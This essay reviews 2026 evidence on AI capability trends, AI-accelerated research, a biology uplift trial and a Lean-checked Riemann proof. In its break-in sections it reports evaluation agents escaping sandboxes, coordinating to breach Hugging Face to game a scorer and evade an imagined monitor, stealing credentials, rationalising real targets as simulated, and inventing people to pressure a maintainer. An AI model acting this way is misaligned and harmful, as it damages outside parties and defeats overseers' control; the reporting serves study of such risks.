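These results are strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat what they have practised, but much weaker evidence that they can learn on the job, because Astra's weights stay fixed while it plays. The game also signals immediately when a level is finished, which rarely happens with a week's work in an office. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

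### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. Skilled people do each task while METR times them. The length of the task is the average time of those who succeed, or an estimate if nobody does.
2. The model attempts the same tasks.
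3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of a task.
4. The model's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

One can write the curve as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds at half of two-hour tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore half an hour. Neither figure says how long the model itself takes, which may be a few minutes.

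Models soon became too capable for the tasks to measure well. METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. Two months later, Ajeya Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for the model Anthropic had released ten weeks earlier. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, leaving very few that might show its limit.

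Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March she expected more than 100 hours, and she wondered whether the measure would still mean much by then. A one-hour bug is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes a team a year usually consists of many shorter tasks. If agents could do 80-hour tasks reliably and keep good records, some could manage others, and together they might complete a project of any size. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't work completely, because people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing it up well might itself take two months.

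In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results and found that AI had nearly as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with thirty-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid early growth in time horizons may have come from models progressing through this easier range. The leading models of 2026 were well past it.

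The other reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), examines the human times. It found that a systematic error in them as large as the usual differences between people would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, a rise from four hours to eight becomes a rise from two to four, which is still one doubling. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would distort the doubling time more. ErnestScribbler could not check, for example, whether METR had given its hardest tasks to its best people. If it had, those tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than METR's times suggest, and progress has been faster than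 the chart shows.

### The November update and tasks that need judgement

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. On the original chart, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every four months, or grew eightfold in a year. METR found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

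The update also tested judgement, because choosing what to work on and recognising good work are important parts of research. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR described the performance of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and that of models a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". Some press reports said METR's staff found none of the designs useful, which is harsher than METR's own description. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

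Models are still weaker at judgement than at programming, but they have improved at least in designing evaluations. Nobody can yet say how fast they have improved, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Only an expert can tell whether an evaluation is good, and experts may disagree.

Judgement may also improve more slowly, since developers can't easily reward a model for it. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have seen the same speed-up. Performance can also differ greatly between fields. METR (2026) reported in a January note that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks, partly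 because the models had poor vision. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

### OpenAI's figures for its own research

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks that OpenAI's staff gave them, rather than benchmark tasks designed as tests. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

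The rates vary widely around the averages. The table adds some from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The table mixes broad categories with specific jobs, so some rows may overlap.

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
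|---|---|
| Monitoring a model's training | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

The low rates for writing code are surprising, given how well models do on programming tests. Many of those tests use small, self-contained problems, while the software that runs a leading model is large, changes often and must be both fast and correct.

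OpenAI warns that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks people delegated, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. If agents' success rates stayed at 60% on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones, an increase in the share of easy tasks from 26% to 72% would still double the overall success rate, from 23% to 46%. The bias could also go the other way, since researchers who trust an agent more will probably give it harder work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents were getting more complex and longer-running tasks between January and August, so a drift towards easy tasks seems unlikely to explain most of the rise.

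People still came up with nearly all the main ideas. When OpenAI's researchers named the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the report, researchers working on the first stage of training said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming agent. One said Codex had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change.

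### Naam's objection

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. He estimates that agents' 80% time horizon, the length of task they complete successfully 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. By his figures, extrapolating from METR's chart gives nearly nine hours for OpenAI's agents and about six for Google's, or 33 and 41 times as long.

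Naam also says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. If so, forecasts that extrapolate METR's trend to superintelligence are using the wrong trend.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. One can put them into METR's formula, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the midpoints on a scale of doublings), and solve for *h* and *b*:

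| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Calculated 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Calculated 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 80% row supports Naam, and the October figure matches his. But at 50% success, the same data imply that the horizon doubled about every five months, which is not far from METR's four. The calculation is crude because it uses only two success rates for each month, and it is especially crude at 80%, because 16 minutes is far below the task lengths used in the calculation. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable at short ones.

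Some failures in real work have little to do with a task's length. A researcher may describe the task badly, or the agent may lack permission to open a file. If 15% of all tasks fail for reasons like these, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so even a large gain in ability hardly lengthens its 80% horizon. Naam tries to correct for some of these failures, but nobody knows exactly how many there are.

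### How both sets of numbers can be right

METR and OpenAI also measure the length of a task differently. METR usually times a skilled programmer who has never seen the code, while OpenAI estimates how long the work would take a person at the company. If a fault takes an outsider five hours to fix and someone who knows the system half an hour, an agent that fixes it has done a five-hour task on METR's scale and a half-hour task on OpenAI's. Naam acknowledges that forecasters already expected this difference to produce a gap of up to tenfold. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would reduce his 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about 3.3-fold.

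The tasks are also easier than real work in ways other than length. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists several differences that METR itself had acknowledged in its original set. Software could score every task, none involved working with other agents, few limited the use of resources, and few penalized mistakes. In a company, an error can ruin an expensive training run. Models that could do none of the tasks in 2019 can now do most of them, which is surely some evidence of growing ability, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. But this progress is poor evidence of exactly how long a job an employer could hand over to them.

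Passing a test is also a lower standard than doing acceptable work. METR's *Notes* include a study of code changes that AI agents wrote for a well-known programming benchmark. All the changes passed the automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half.

The benchmarks, then, seem to be roughly right about the direction and speed of improvement on well-defined tasks, and Naam is right that nobody should read them as a description of what an agent can do unsupervised. His conclusion that AI will change research slowly needs more support, because an agent doesn't have to be reliable to be useful. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and checking its work takes 20 minutes. If the researcher lets the agent try first and redoes the failures, the average cost is

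20 + 0.54 × 180 ≈ 117 minutes

instead of 180, so an agent that fails more than half the time still saves about a third of the researcher's time. But if checking takes two hours, the average rises to 217 minutes and the agent is worse than useless. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's researchers found that work which looked finished could contain mistakes that took a lot of effort to correct. Agents will therefore speed up some parts of research far more than others, depending partly on how quickly a person can tell good work from bad.

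OpenAI's staff think the agents are worth having. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices. In a survey, the median respondent said a team would give up 40% of its people to keep its agents for three months. The usage is probably better evidence, because the survey posed a hypothetical choice to people whose employer sells the product.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

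Time saved on individual tasks does not show how much faster the models themselves improve. METR examined this directly in an assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November, after its staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the assessment at length on his blog thezvi, their access included test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training efficiency, internal surveys, records of who had contributed what, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

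METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The main evidence it could publish was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

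METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

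In informal polls, staff gave much higher figures for their own work, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, but it is at least compatible with a doubling overall. By the bottleneck formula, people who became 12 times as fast at 55% of their work and no faster at the rest would double their total speed.

Readers have several reasons to doubt the estimate. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and METR said this was not ideal. Staff at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret the evidence they had seen.

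The visible evidence has other weaknesses. METR noted that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and could overstate the real improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the leading models since late 2024. These figures are consistent with a doubling at one company that started behind, so it is too early to conclude that the whole field has doubled its pace.

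An independent experiment earlier in 2026 found much smaller effects. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR gave six models up to $10,000 each per run to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took about $2,500 worth of human work. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved the time by about 1% and 1.5%, and GPT-5 made no real progress. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI ideas were usable, but many were not very original.

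The speedrun is a hard test because people had already spent thousands of hours finding the easy improvements. It also had the models work alone, whereas Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people. METR found that AI working entirely by itself had not yet made a highly significant contribution to the most important stages of training, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

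### Why gaps may not stop the loop

Since I. J. Good, arguments for recursive self-improvement have usually started with a machine that designs machines better than any person can. If Anthropic's figures are right, AI is speeding up its own development well before that point. People choose the research questions and judge the results, while agents write code, run experiments and monitor training. The agents' weaknesses matter less because they work with people who don't share them.

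This undermines the inference that an AI lacking an important ability can't help create it. An agent that forgets everything at the end of a session can still test hundreds of ways to make a network remember, if someone tells it what to try and keeps the results. Patel may be right that such a machine could not solve continual learning by itself, but a research team could still solve it sooner with such machines than without them.

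However, research can become faster without continuing to accelerate. If AI doubles the speed of research and then adds nothing more, ten years of progress takes five. McDermott's objection that each improvement may be smaller than the one before therefore still applies. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in its conclusion.

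Human judgement could limit how much AI speeds up research. If choosing directions and checking results take a quarter of the effort and AI never gets better at them, research could become at most four times as fast, even if programming and experiments were instant. Help Net Security reports that agents at OpenAI still rarely did high-level planning in August, although the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The limit would disappear if models acquired this judgement too, and METR's results on designing evaluations show some progress towards that. Infobae reports that one OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer.

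## Break-ins by AI agents and the evidence on misuse in 2026

On the weekend of 11 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, but nobody had told them to attack anyone outside the test.

Until then, people who argued that AI could be dangerous without being general had relied mostly on hypothetical attackers. The break-in was a real case, though an imperfect one. The agents ran on general-purpose language models, so it is evidence about AI with uneven abilities, and only indirectly about narrow AI. It also involved no human criminal, which makes it closer to the accidents Marcus had in mind when he argued in 2023 that a system's power depends on its access.

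### From a test to a break-in

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to get a secret piece of text, called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it. To measure their full abilities, OpenAI switched off safeguards that its products normally have, and relied on a sealed environment to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

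Neither barrier held. Ajeya Cotra and a colleague from METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI going through what the agents had written, both to one another and in their own reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives these totals up to 13 July:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Agents that used an improvised message board | About 1,200 |
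| Messages and files they exchanged on it | More than 70,000 |
| Agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 |

About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure. They took credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code. They also changed some private source code, but the change never reached a released product. They used a stranger's account on one service for storage and took over an application that belonged to a customer of another service.

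Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The known harm was mostly the theft and the work of securing the systems again.

The attack lost most of its force early on 12 July, when a large group of agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. METR could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI did not connect its own test with the break-in until 20 July.

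### What the agents were after

Early reports said the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. In July, Fortune (2026) described them as searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions, and quoted a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

In August, METR concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. It looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. In their written reasoning, 97 showed an interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Scoring seemed to be the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. METR used AI to sort the reasoning into these categories and had no time to check the results closely, so the ranking of the motives is more reliable than the figures.

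Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, probably because the flaw in some of those programs can't be used to get the flag. These tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents had large budgets and rarely gave up, so those with impossible tasks kept looking for some way to pass.

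### Number, speed and shared messages

Having many agents is useful for hacking because only one of them has to find a weakness. But an attack on a well-run company usually takes several discoveries, and then numbers help much less unless the agents can communicate. Suppose a break-in needs three discoveries, and any one agent has a 1-in-500 chance of making each. The chance that somebody gets in is:

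- 1 in 125 million for a single agent
- about 1 in 180,000 for 700 agents that cannot communicate
- (1 − (499/500)⁷⁰⁰)³, or about 43%, for 700 agents that share every discovery

The figures are invented, and real discoveries are less independent because copies of one model tend to miss the same things. But the break-in followed this pattern. One agent found working credentials and posted them, and later found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and shared the result, and hundreds then dropped other work to join in. A third agent made the next advance that afternoon. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent could not have reached alone.

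The message board also made up for the agents' lack of long-term memory, because an agent's posts remained after its run ended. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then directed hundreds of others. This was a crude version of the arrangement Cotra had imagined in March, in which agents with good records manage one another. The agents shared what they found in ordinary text, not by combining changes to their weights, the kind of sharing that had alarmed Hinton.

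The agents' speed mattered mainly because the defenders were slower. The board carried a new message or file about every six seconds on average, day and night. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over the weekend. OpenAI says they went from a foothold on a single server to high-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, so a security team that waits until Monday to discuss Saturday's alerts would be too late to stop them.

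It is less clear how well the agents cooperated. They appointed owners for shared equipment and let others veto risky plans, and some followed these rules sensibly. But one agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, heard nothing, and went ahead. Others kept making wrong predictions, based on very little evidence, about when their machines would restart. METR could not say how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

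### A check that did not exist

The attack was unnecessary. Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they could have submitted it and passed. They didn't because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a second program would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI was not running any such program, but hundreds of agents attacked a company largely to learn how to get past it.

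Many agents also had no clear idea how the attack would help. The agent that made the afternoon's advance wrote that old records might contain something new and that it had plenty of budget left. Some agents thought Hugging Face might host the scoring program or the test machines, but METR could not find a good reason for this belief.

METR had reported in May that AI agents had significantly worse judgement than human experts, and these agents had the same weakness. That is a cause for concern, because poor judgement was part of the reason they attacked in July. They could hack well enough to get in, but didn't understand their situation well enough to see that they had no need to.

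However, the agents lacked two kinds of judgement, which would have led to different results. If they had known how the scoring worked, they would probably have cheated quietly and left Hugging Face alone, and OpenAI would have received excellent but false test results. Only more respect for the limits of the task would have led them to report that it was impossible. In their reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was outside the task and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, so they did not lack the relevant knowledge. One agent refused to join for this reason. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using its stolen access. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

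The investigation behind these conclusions had limits. The agents' records were so long that METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, to read most of them. METR said it could not rule out that the model had misled it. OpenAI chose the dates covered, agreed the seven questions with METR, and could remove confidential material. METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from a few exceptions it described.

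### What it says about superintelligence

The break-in shows that AI with serious weaknesses can harm an organisation that has nothing to do with it, but it provides much less evidence about superintelligence. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in METR's report suggests that they sought lasting control of anything. A skilled team of human hackers could have done everything they did, and OpenAI itself compares their behaviour with coordinated attacks by traditional groups. By 13 July, the agents had failed to find the general way of fooling the scoring program that they were looking for, and Hugging Face shut them out by ordinary means.

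The agents also did not seem very concerned with their own survival. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results would help the others. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, and its peers urged it on. It concluded that its own chances were already poor and called the sacrifice "rational."

Hinton had argued that a capable system would seek control because control helps with almost any goal. METR found a small example of this in 66 of the 100 agents it examined, which showed a broad interest in getting credentials or shared equipment, beyond any particular use they had for them. A simpler possible explanation is that the agents learned to do this in training. OpenAI found that while it was training the research model, the model sometimes earned rewards by exploiting parts of its environment that it was not meant to touch, and did so more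 often as training went on. The agents may have been repeating a habit that had worked before, rather than reasoning that power would be useful. The difference hardly matters to the victims of a break-in, but it is important for prevention because developers can stop rewarding a habit.

### The breaches at three other organisations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The earliest cases dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

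The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the tests. When they came across real systems, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise. But the three models reacted differently to signs that the systems were real:

| Model | What it reached | When it saw signs that the target was real |
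|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran its malicious software, including one at a security company | Argued itself back into believing in the simulation |
| An internal research model | One company's online application | Stopped |

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that the attack would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the date on the machines was 2026. No competent person would make this mistake, and it led to 15 real systems running malicious software. Anthropic points out that the newest model behaved best, but that model and Mythos 5 had only one run each, which is weak evidence of a trend.

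That same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found problems in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs.

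In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the outcome had depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

AISI's rate of ten runs in 122 is about 2,000 times Anthropic's, but the two are not comparable because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and a very hard task, while Anthropic searched every run in which a model might have got online.

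### The same attack, model after model

Incidents like these are hard to learn from because they differ in so many ways. AISI also tests models on a simulated company network that stays the same from one model to the next. A full attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. An attempt counts as a success only if the model completes all 32 steps by itself.

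| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – |

AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and that Opus 4.6 was the next best at that point. In a later round, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six times and also completed a second simulated network, which no model had managed before, in three of ten attempts.

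With only ten attempts each, luck could easily explain the difference between three successes and six, but much less easily the difference between none and six. On long tasks, a small improvement in reliability at each step can take a model from rarely succeeding to usually succeeding. By LeCun's formula for accumulating errors, a model that finishes 30% of 32-step attacks gets each step right about 96.3% of the time, and one that finishes 60% does so about 98.4% of the time.

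The simulation is easier than a real attack on a careful company because it has no defenders watching, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. So the results show that a leading model can take over a poorly defended network without help, but not that it could do the same to a bank.

### Whether bad security explains the break-ins

A common reply is that people made mistakes and the machines merely encountered them, and there is a lot of evidence for this. Anthropic told its models something false about their surroundings, and says the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The Claude models got in through weaknesses as basic as poor passwords. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, and many Hugging Face users had left credentials exposed on the public internet.

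Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several warnings. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents taking the same test, and the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI paused its hacking tests after an outage in early July, but restarted them on 7 July.

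The incidents seem unlikely to have been a publicity stunt to show off powerful products, though the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators asked whether they were. Hugging Face called the police without knowing whose agents were involved, and AISI, which has no product to sell, published an account of its own failings.

The more serious reply is right that better precautions would have prevented most of the damage. Weak security made the break-ins possible, but it doesn't explain why the agents attempted them. An ordinary program does not exploit a security flaw to seek a better score. AISI found that impossible tasks did not fully explain the behavior either, because in some runs agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

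Not every weakness was obvious. OpenAI says its agents got out partly through previously unknown flaws in widely used software. OpenAI has some incentive to make the defenses its models overcame sound strong, but the software's developer worked with OpenAI to reproduce and fix the flaws.

The clearest evidence comes from AISI's simulated network, because its security did not change. Opus 4.6 never completed the attack and a later model completed it six times in ten, so the difference must come from the models. AISI also says that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not review that decision quickly enough as models improved. Precautions that are adequate for one model can be inadequate for the next, so "misconfigured" partly means that people had configured the test for weaker models.

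The reply is strongest for everyday use, because the agents in these tests lacked safeguards that the companies' products have. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software it gives customers could reduce its models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. Independent researchers have not confirmed this figure. Even a hundredfold reduction may leave many incidents if people use agents heavily enough. If one unprotected run in 100 attacked an outside system, one protected run in 10,000 would, or about a hundred in a million runs.

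### Novices in a biology laboratory

The evidence on biological weapons is much less alarming, at least for the models of 2025. In the argument about narrow capability, a person supplies what the AI lacks, which in biology would include the ability to do physical lab work. Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026).

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Between June and August 2025, both groups attempted laboratory tasks that resemble steps in work with viruses. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose a flattering measure of success afterwards.

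Four people in the group with language models (5.2%) completed the whole workflow, which was the main measure, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. That difference is too small to mean anything. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance on any of them.

The researchers later combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so language models might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

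The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect. If language models had doubled the success rate on the main measure, to about 13%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference less than a third of the time. The trial also tested only novices. Someone who lacks only one of the necessary skills might benefit more than they did, or hardly at all.

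Practical differences between hacking and biology probably explain much of the contrast. An agent attacking software can see within seconds whether an attempt has worked, and hundreds of copies can try at once. Even with better models, a failed attempt in a laboratory may still take a week, and advice still won't give a beginner steady hands.

They may still remove others. A beginner often fails without knowing why, and a model that could reliably diagnose the problem from a description or a photograph would be more useful than one that explains the textbook procedure well. Models have improved a great deal on puzzles and hacking tests since the trial, but nobody can tell from those results how much of the improvement would carry over to laboratory work. Finding out would require repeating the trial with newer models. The models in the original trial were already more than six months old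 when it was published, and a repeat would probably have the same problem.

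## The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026 and the abilities still missing

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Independent checkers certified the proof the next day, and some reports give that date for the announcement. Several people who worry about AI had said years earlier that AI solving this problem would be a warning sign, so people almost immediately began arguing about what the proof meant.

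### What Alpöge and Claude each did

The Riemann hypothesis states that the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, all have a real part of exactly one-half. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that this means the number of primes up to *n* is within roughly √*n* of what one would expect if each whole number *x* had an independent 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime. For example, one would expect about 78,627 primes up to one million. There are 78,498, so the error is 129, while √*n* is 1,000.

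AI had been getting closer to a proof for months. In August, Anthropic published a partial result that Claude had found while attempting the full problem. Mathematicians already knew that every non-trivial zero lies within 1/2 of the line where the hypothesis puts it, and by October an AI proof had reduced that bound to 3/8. The timeline in Alpöge's note, which the blog thezvi describes, runs from a related OpenAI announcement on 6 October to 16 November.

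His approach goes back to 1969, when Sergei Stepanov found a new proof of a similar statement in a simpler mathematical setting that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at each point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point, there can be at most ten points. Mathematicians differentiate the polynomial to confirm that a zero is repeated, but there is no straightforward way to differentiate a whole number.

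Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports Alpöge's account of what he and Claude each contributed. He substituted a long chain of mathematical transformations for the repeated zeros, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested √*X* links, or a thousand when *X* is a million. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He also admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that his description of them might make no sense.

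An employee of the company that sells Claude wrote the only account of this division of labour, when the company was about to go public. That is a reason for some caution about how much Claude contributed. Anyone can check whether the proof is correct without relying on that account, because Alpöge released the whole proof.

### How volunteers checked 17 million lines

Alpöge released about 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, instead of an ordinary paper. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. Mathlib is a shared library of definitions and theorems written in Lean.

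The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement that IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reproduces. They checked four things:

1. **Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis correctly.** Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement and not an easier one.** Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
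4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

The third check was necessary because Lean can't check whether a theorem labelled "Riemann hypothesis" actually states the hypothesis. The fourth guards against bugs in the proof checkers. Before the certification, Aaronson warned that bugs in Lean had in the past allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such bugs. A bug in one checker is unlikely to be present in another written by different people in a different language. Two of the checkers have also been proved, assuming standard set theory, to be incapable of accepting a false proof.

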